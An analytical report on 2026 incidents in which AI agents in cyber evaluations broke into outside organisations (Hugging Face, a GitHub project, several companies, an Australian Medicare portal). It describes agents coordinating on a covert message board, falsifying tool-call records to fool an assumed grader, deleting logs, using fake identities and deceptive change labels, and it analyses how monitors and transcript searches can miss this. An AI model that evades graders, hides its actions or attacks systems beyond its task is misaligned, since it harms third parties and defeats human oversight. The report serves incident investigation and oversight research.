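Those payloads include attempts to search Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, query other language models through Hugging Face and delete evidence. Each payload shows what an agent prepared, but it may not have run or succeeded. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* notes that it isn't clear whether the attempts to download Slack messages worked. Hugging Face's server logs would be better evidence of whether they did.

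The total of 80,000 also can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,613 actions, because an agent could store the same program several times, prepare one and never use it, or carry out many actions with a single program.

The researchers told Hugging Face about the links on 21 September. According to Swarm traces, the company confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation and described them as duplicates of ones it already had. The match is good evidence that the links came from this attack, and it supports Hugging Face's decoding. It can't confirm events in Hugging Face's reconstruction that left no trace in the links.

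During its original response, Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list of links. The links had been public for more than two months and contained API keys and other sensitive data. The company had revoked the keys in July, but the links still exposed details of its internal network. At Hugging Face's request, the researchers removed those details from the published dataset, along with usernames and repository names. They also withheld any material they hadn't decoded.

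OpenAI learned of the findings on 24 September. A spokesperson said the company hadn't had a chance to review the report but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. The company expected checking cases and notifying affected organisations to take months.

### Traces with no known operator

The short links could be tied to OpenAI because they contained unusual details, including the reference to its internal Artifactory, and because Hugging Face could compare them with its own evidence. Many public traces lack both distinctive details and separate evidence to compare them with.

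Transluce, a nonprofit research group, publishes reports on AI agents' activity on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five from September and October 2026. One covers hacking attempts that left traces on urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. Another describes agents using aggressive methods to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

In two of the five cases, both from Transluce's volunteer blog, the model and its operator are unknown. In the first, someone's agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner and answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models. One of the two workflows split its code across 42 web addresses. The link to the test makes the task much clearer but does little to identify the operator, because many organisations use the same test. A reference to a private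 server would narrow down the possible operators much further.

The second case involves searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery. Transluce calls this only a possible new task for agents. The addresses can show what someone searched for, but a person running an ordinary script could have made the same searches.

A third volunteer report, about public benchmark runs, identifies the models. Versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to block bots. Transluce found no confirmed case of a successful bypass, but one may have succeeded without leaving a public trace.

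In the two cases with no known operator, the missing evidence is probably in the logs of whoever ran the agents or provided the model. Hugging Face got its answer within days because OpenAI happened to contact it about the credentials. An archive that receives strange searches through a scanning service may never learn which company to ask.

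## What the agents' own transcripts could prove

From late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read many of the attacking agents' transcripts, including the reasoning text. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could cause serious harm, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

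### The terms of access

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the origin of the behaviour in training.

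OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it gave the researchers free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so many of the others appear as paraphrases that readers can't check.

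The researchers also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, but it is reasonable to suspect that the tone is gentler than it would have been if they hadn't needed OpenAI's goodwill.

### What the researchers read

The researchers' first source was a copy of the agents' main message board in Artifactory. It holds about 1.2 million entries, but most are fragments of files that the agents had split up to fit. With those files reassembled, the copy contains about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a few thousand items that the researchers couldn't classify.

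The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The message board is slightly weaker evidence because agents may have deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages before 13 July, but every attempt failed, and the agents had little reason to delete anything. The researchers had no transcripts from the following week, however, so they couldn't rule out later deletions.

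The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from entries where an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 300, the method puts entry 250 at 10:15. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one.

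The estimates agree well with OpenAI's timeline. The researchers put the first successful theft of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. For the first command an agent ran there, the times are about 16:00 and 16:07. The estimates are precise enough to follow the attack, but not always to tell which of two agents had an idea first.

### What the agents were doing

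Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given one of these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found the message board and asked for help.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a grader they had only assumed was there, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

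Once the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. They divided the work, named owners for shared resources and vetoed one another's plans. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The agent that ran a harmful command was often carrying out another agent's plan, and Hugging Face's server logs could show only the command.

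### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

These findings depend on how much of the agents' activity the transcripts cover. To measure this, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
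| Found the likely agent, but its transcript stops before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the figures Wijk and colleagues give in the text (93, six and one) add up to 100, so one of the middle rows is probably too high by one.

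On the figures in the text, the dataset includes the authors of 99 of the 100 messages. A confidence interval shows how far the true share might be from 99%. Let p be the share of all messages whose authors are missing. The upper limit for p is the value at which a sample of 100 would contain one missing author or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025.

The solution is p = 5.4%. With the matching lower limit, this gives a 95% interval of 94.6% to almost 100% for the share of messages whose authors are in the dataset. The researchers write that the share is "well over 95%", which is a little stronger than this sample supports.

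Based on 93 of 100 messages, the same method gives an interval of 86% to 97% for the share that a transcript shows being written. If the correct count is 92, the interval is 85% to 96%. The researchers' estimate of a bit over 90% is well inside both.

This measures coverage of messages, and coverage of harmful actions could be lower. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's name, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but the agents also passed some files through outside services. An AI agent did the tracing, and any false match would inflate the measured coverage.

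Even so, the test was probably the most valuable thing the researchers did. Until mid-August they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their source and succeeded with three. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more careful search, then traced about 25% of a larger sample of roughly 300. Most of the activity was clearly missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 of them. Without the tracing, the published account would have been based on a minority of the evidence, chosen by the company under investigation, and would have left out the discovery that some of the transcripts were false.

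### False entries in the transcripts

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so many of them wanted to change what it would see. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in doing this, and about 50% did under looser criteria.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents succeeded in falsifying the record of a tool call, so the transcript shows one command but the machine ran another. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests like this one, and no agent that used the technique to disguise a large amount of activity.

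The technique also had limits that help an investigator. An agent couldn't use it to receive information that the transcript didn't show, and the transcript recorded the steps needed to set it up. Anyone who finds those steps knows that the tool results after them need checking against another source.

Agents that had already seen a flag also sought to erase the evidence. Many edited log files that they could reach, although they usually recognised that a grader would use a different copy. The researchers found no case of an agent changing an entry already in its transcript.

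### Can OpenAI's statement also be true?

In its August report, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The transcripts it gave the researchers contained false tool results. OpenAI presumably knew this, because it had received a draft with the finding on 19 August, a week before both reports came out.

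The two accounts are consistent if "affected" means that an agent changed a log after it was written. Nobody has found a case of that. The log was unaltered but wrong, because the logging software correctly recorded a false result from a machine that the agent controlled.

The statement could also be true because false entries had no grader or monitor to mislead, which would be less reassuring. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in July. A third possibility is that OpenAI's monitors read a separate record that the agents couldn't influence, but its report doesn't describe one.

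The first explanation seems the most likely. If it is right, the statement shouldn't reassure us much, because a monitor reading the transcript would have seen "SPOOFTEST" just as the researchers did. To catch such an entry, a monitor needs a record from outside the agent's machine. The automated investigation that OpenAI announced in October compares transcripts with network logs, so it might detect a false entry that hid network traffic. It would probably miss one that hid a change to a local file.

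### What it means to find nothing

The researchers looked for subtle or extensive falsification and found none. How much this rules out depends on the search's recall, the share of real cases it would detect.

Let q be the rate of subtle falsification, s the recall and n the number of transcripts. Each transcript produces a finding with probability qs, so the probability of finding nothing at all is

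(1 − qs)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nqs).

This falls to 5% when nqs is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is no higher than about

3 / (n × s).

The table applies this to 1,300 transcripts.

| Recall for subtle falsification | Highest rate consistent with finding none | Transcripts out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.46% | 6 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 30 |
| 1% | 23% | 300 |
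| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

The formula treats the transcripts as a sample of similar runs. If the question is only about the 1,300 runs themselves, a search with perfect recall would leave no doubt, but at low recall the answer is almost the same as in the table.

Nobody measured the recall, but it appears to have been imperfect even for the obvious tests. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false records. The later search found 96 but missed one by the agent that had founded the message board. Recall was presumably lower for subtle cases, and Wijk and colleagues point out that sufficiently successful tampering might leave nothing in the transcript to detect. Recall for that kind of falsification is zero, so no number of clean transcripts could put an upper limit on how often it happened.

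Investigators could measure the search's recall by planting false entries in copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it found all 20 of 20, they could be 95% confident that its recall was at least 86%, and the limit on the falsification rate would be about 0.27%. Both figures would apply only to falsification that resembled the planted entries.

### Would serious tampering have left a trail?

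Another reason the researchers doubt that serious tampering took place is that they found no cases of intermediate severity. They argue that the tests they saw were far less serious than tampering that erases its own traces, and that agents progressing from one to the other would have left some intermediate cases.

The history of the technique for producing false records suggests that no agent learned to erase its traces. Agents improved the technique in stages between 9 and 11 July, and when they posted a new version on the message board, others copied it. By the end of the first day, at least 30 runs had produced a false record. An agent that learned to erase its traces would probably have announced that too. The researchers saw no such announcement, though they didn't search thoroughly for one.

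But the argument also depends on recall. Suppose serious tampering would follow five attempts of middling severity, and the search would detect each with probability s. The chance of missing all five is (1 − s)⁵, which is 3% if s is 50% but 59% if s is 10%. An agent could also skip these attempts by using a tool that another agent had already tested.

The transcripts also provide the weakest evidence about the end of a run, when serious falsification was most likely. An agent that wanted to fake a proper solution would do so shortly before submitting its answer. Some transcripts stop early, and the researchers didn't closely examine how agents behaved when submitting. However, widespread faking is less likely because many agents never got that far. A large share of the runs ended abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, apparently because something external shut them down.

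The researchers' argument is therefore good evidence that serious tampering hadn't become common by 13 July. It is much weaker evidence that no agent had managed it, and it doesn't cover the following week, when agents gained far more control over OpenAI's systems.

### AI analysts

People couldn't have read all the transcripts in the time available. If each of the 1,300 transcripts held a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. Many were several times longer. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of further agents, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. As at Hugging Face, safety filters interfered with the analysis at first, until OpenAI provided access without the filters for cyber content.

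The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain, and they think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

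The analysts were also too generous to the agents they studied. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change temporary diagnostics. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

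GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Agents using it wrote 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger dataset. The model was therefore judging the conduct of its own copies, after reading long discussions in which they agreed to help one another. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

When a lenient analyst reports that an agent knowingly broke the rules, the report is probably sound, and a person can check the passage it cites. Its failure to find something is much less reliable as evidence. The researchers' conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, depends on this weaker kind of evidence.

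A model from another developer could have repeated part of the work, and people could then have investigated any points on which the two models disagreed. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many of their errors regardless of developer.

### Reasoning text as evidence of aim

With the reasoning text, the researchers could look directly for the aim that Hugging Face had to infer. They had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every reason the agents gave for joining.

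| Reason in the agent's reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader, or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

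An analyst who picked one main reason for each agent chose the grader for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, while OpenAI, like Hugging Face, describes them as looking for solutions. These accounts do differ, but only slightly, because an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the grader. The researchers also had no time to check the labels carefully. Still, Hugging Face couldn't have told the two aims apart from its server logs, because an agent would download the same private dataset for either.

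The agents' conduct supports what they wrote. They already knew how to calculate their flags, so they had little reason to keep working for days unless they believed that a grader would reject those flags. OpenAI's figures also support their complaint that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is what one would expect if impossible tasks caused the attack, but it doesn't prove that they did.

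The reasoning text is even better evidence of what the agents knew. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

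It is harder to say how many of the agents knew this. The researchers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for it, and found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task. By the formula above, finding none in 30 transcripts is consistent with up to 10% of agents thinking so, even if the check missed no cases.

The false label on the change to Hugging Face's repository was presumably meant to deceive whoever reviewed it, but the search for attempts to deceive people found such reasoning to be rare and weak. Either the agents didn't write down everything that guided their actions, or the AI analysts missed some of what they wrote. Either explanation would make a clean transcript weaker evidence of innocence.

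The text is also hard to read. Agents wrote in clipped phrases full of private terms, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen its flag too early. The researchers mark several of their own paraphrases as uncertain.

Conditions for trusting the agents' reasoning were fairly favourable in this case. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning text, so training was less likely to have taught the agents to disguise it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning and found none, although the recall of this search is also unknown. Some kinds of training can teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning, so an investigator needs to know how a model was trained before deciding how far to trust its reasoning. In this case, OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the report.

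### Why METR wants to rerun the model

A transcript shows what an agent did once, in one set of circumstances. METR had already argued in July that investigators of serious incidents need more than transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For deeper investigations, it would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the data to find out which parts produced the behaviour.

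Investigators could test several open questions by rerunning the model. They could restore an agent to the point where it learned of the attack and tell it exactly how the grader worked. If it then stopped pursuing Hugging Face, the grader had probably been its main aim. If it carried on until it found solutions, OpenAI's account would be more plausible. They could also tell other copies that a person was reading along, or give them a solvable task. As with any counterfactual replay, they would need many runs of each version. Recreating the whole group of 700 agents would be far more expensive than restarting one with its saved messages.

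None of this was possible in August. OpenAI had shut down the internal research model and encrypted it, and told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use it either. The researchers could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after it had broken out of its test environment twice. But OpenAI doesn't say which models it used in its experiments after the incident, including the one in which its commercial instructions and harness greatly reduced attacks on outside systems. If that experiment didn't use the main model, its result may not apply to most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI moved the model into restricted storage and didn't report deleting it, so investigators could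 still run these tests if the company let them.

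## How soon three other 2026 incidents were found

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next few weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that agents in other tests had also attacked outsiders. The institute noticed within days, while Anthropic and OpenAI took weeks or months.

If an agent attacks another organisation's systems and the agent's operator detects the incident, the victim does not know about it until the operator tells them. This second delay, from detection to when the operator tells the victim, is the time to notification.

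### Tor traffic at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

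Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for an open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files through an online transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the malicious code inside.

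On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took 2 to 3.5 days.

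The response was fast, but the detection depended a lot on luck. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without Tor, its visits to GitHub might have been mistaken for the tool downloads that AISI had allowed. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general monitoring, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

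The alert led staff to one run. To find out what had happened in the others, AISI scanned the transcripts with software and had experts analyse them by hand. Ten runs had unsanctioned actions. Nine used Mythos 5 (21% of that model's runs) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are hard to compare because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Because the accounts were shared, GitHub's records alone can't show which run was behind an action.

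AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed, and couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. When someone publicly challenged the agent's proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. An agent might do this whether it knew it was deceiving a real person or thought it was taking part in a realistic exercise.

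The agents' instructions don't settle the question either. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, points out that the agent helped create the evidence about itself by making edits. Someone who saw only the edited activity could have thought it was harmless. The agent never publicly acted on the idea of adopting a new identity, so AISI presumably learned of it from the transcript.

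### Anthropic searches 141,006 old runs

OpenAI's disclosure, rather than an alert, prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the end of the next day, it had identified three incidents.

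The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. With so many runs, software must have done most of the sorting. Anthropic doesn't describe that software or estimate how many real cases it would miss.

The three incidents involved six runs in all. Each took place in a test environment supplied by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online.

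| Model | Runs | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name; took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems; used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company | Suspected that the internet was real, then convinced itself otherwise |
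| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest incidents date from April, so they went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. The evidence was in the transcripts all that time. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machine's clock showed the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

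Anthropic notified all three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it managed to reach had not detected the activity. Mythos 5 had published its package on PyPI, a public registry whose security systems removed it after about an hour. But a registry can recognise malicious code without knowing who wrote it, and Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until its own search.

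The transcripts included reasoning text, so Anthropic could say more than AISI about what its models believed. It concludes that the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of the models' values. This is a reasonable reading of the research model's run, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that models which kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But in its detailed account, it gives that reason for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs and no reason for the other two.

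Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and the chance to query the models. At OpenAI, METR's researchers hadn't been able to query the main model.

### A breach in OpenAI's stored runs

OpenAI was also searching its old records. In June, as part of an internal evaluation, it had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November.

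The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

The agent had discovered that it could send instructions through the portal's public reporting page without an account or password, and the server would carry them out. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

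OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days. The Hugging Face attack had prompted OpenAI to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it found the run during that review. Services Australia had detected nothing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

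At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Kwon can't know what the agency would have discovered later, but the 12 weeks that passed without an alarm are good evidence for his answer.

By then, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told over 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It had also confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, though some of that data was already public.

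### How a new question finds old incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI had each kept their transcripts for reasons other than answering the question they asked in July. Evaluation records that show whether a model solved a task can also show which servers it contacted while working on it. An operator who learns of a new kind of failure can therefore check whether it has already happened, without rerunning anything. A live alert can't do this, because it applies only the rules in force at the time.

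The search is possible only if the records still exist. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, its review on 23 July couldn't have covered anything before 24 April and might have missed the earliest incidents. If OpenAI had deleted records after 30 days, it would have lost those of the Medicare run before documenting it in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so the review won't reveal earlier breaches.

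A search also needs a marker, a feature that separates harmful runs from the rest. Anthropic looked for evidence of internet access, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also reports. This was a very good marker for environments that should have been sealed, because even a harmless run should not have reached the internet. It would have been nearly useless at AISI, which had given every agent internet access, or for the Medicare run, whose task was to find information online.

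Suppose an operator has stored 100,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and every harmful run used the internet. If the environments were sealed, a configuration mistake also let 0.1% of the harmless runs online, while if they were open, 90% of the harmless runs used the internet. In the open environments, the operator could search for runs in which the agent created an account on an outside website, instead of searching for internet use. This happened in 2% of the harmless runs and six of the 10 harmful ones.

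| Environment | Marker | Harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Any internet use | 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Open | Any internet use | 89,991 | 10 of 10 |
| Open | New account on an outside website | 2,000 | 6 of 10 |

The same marker leaves staff with only 110 runs to read in the sealed environments, but about 90,000 in the open ones. Searching for new accounts cuts the reading to about 2,000 runs but misses four harmful ones. That search might have found AISI's agent with its fake identities, but not the Medicare breach, which didn't require an account.

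A search can also miss incidents if it leaves out the wrong runs. Anthropic searched runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, so it first had to identify those runs, and the incidents had happened because two companies were wrong about which runs had that possibility. The selection would be fairly safe if Anthropic used network records, but it could repeat the original mistake if Anthropic relied on the environments' documentation.

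Anthropic later searched its archive again, this time for breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites. At the October hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts". "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The search's recall, the share of actual breaches it would find, matters more than the number of transcripts. A search for government web addresses would produce a list of runs that staff could check, whereas one that relied on a model to recognise a break-in might miss an agent that described its actions as research.

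AISI is now auditing its past evaluations as well. It learned some of what to look for from its July agents, such as invented identities and messages to software maintainers. The audit should therefore be good at finding similar behaviour, but it may be worse at finding harmful behaviour that takes a different form.

### The delay in telling Services Australia

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. OpenAI was responsible for only some of the causes of the total delay.

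| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency reading it | 35½ hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | 4 days 4 hours |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the time from breach to email as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

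OpenAI attributed the wait after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave a similar explanation at the hearing and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

The portal had a flaw that anyone could exploit without a password, and it stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. Checking before reporting has some value, because a false report wastes the recipient's time and may lead it to take a working service offline. But Services Australia also had to validate the flaw itself, and it could have started in August. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday, while it was still investigating.

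OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the incident, writing to an inbox where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Such an inbox is a normal place to report a software flaw, but this message also reported a break-in by OpenAI's own agent. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. According to KBC, Kwon explained that OpenAI's staff saw the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

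The message also moved slowly inside the government. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Albanese's office didn't hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six cases that didn't include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, incidents that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware suggests would explain the omission. Delaying a public announcement can give the victim time to fix the flaw, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim.

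Late notification can also weaken the evidence. On 18 September, Services Australia's security team was still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported, which required logs from 91 days earlier. An organisation that deletes its server logs after 30 or 60 days would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own agent's actions.

It isn't publicly known whether the agency's logs confirmed that account. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review but hadn't released the full report. Albanese described the breach's direct implications as minor. The recommendations include having officials consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but don't create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber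 Risks* (2026) points out.

### Which delay was longer

The table compares the three cases. Time to notification starts when the agent's operator recognised the incident.

| | AISI | Anthropic | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert about Tor traffic | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Record used | Network monitoring, then transcripts | Stored transcripts | OpenAI's stored runs |
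| Time to detection | 2 to 3½ days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest cases | At most 54 days for OpenAI; the agency didn't detect it |
| Time to notification | At most 8 days for GitHub | 3 days | At least 29 days |
| Still unknown | When the agent understood that its actions were real | How many cases the search missed | Whether the agency's logs confirm OpenAI's account |

AISI's figure for GitHub is an upper limit because AISI notified the company before publishing its report, which Willison (2026) linked to on 5 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, so AISI is not the only source for that claim.

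Anthropic took a long time to detect its incidents but reported them quickly once it had, so better monitoring would have helped its victims far more than faster notification. OpenAI was slow to do both. If it had written to Services Australia as soon as it documented the breach, the agency would have learned of it 29 days earlier. OpenAI would have needed only a rule about when to contact a victim and someone with the authority to do it, not new technology.

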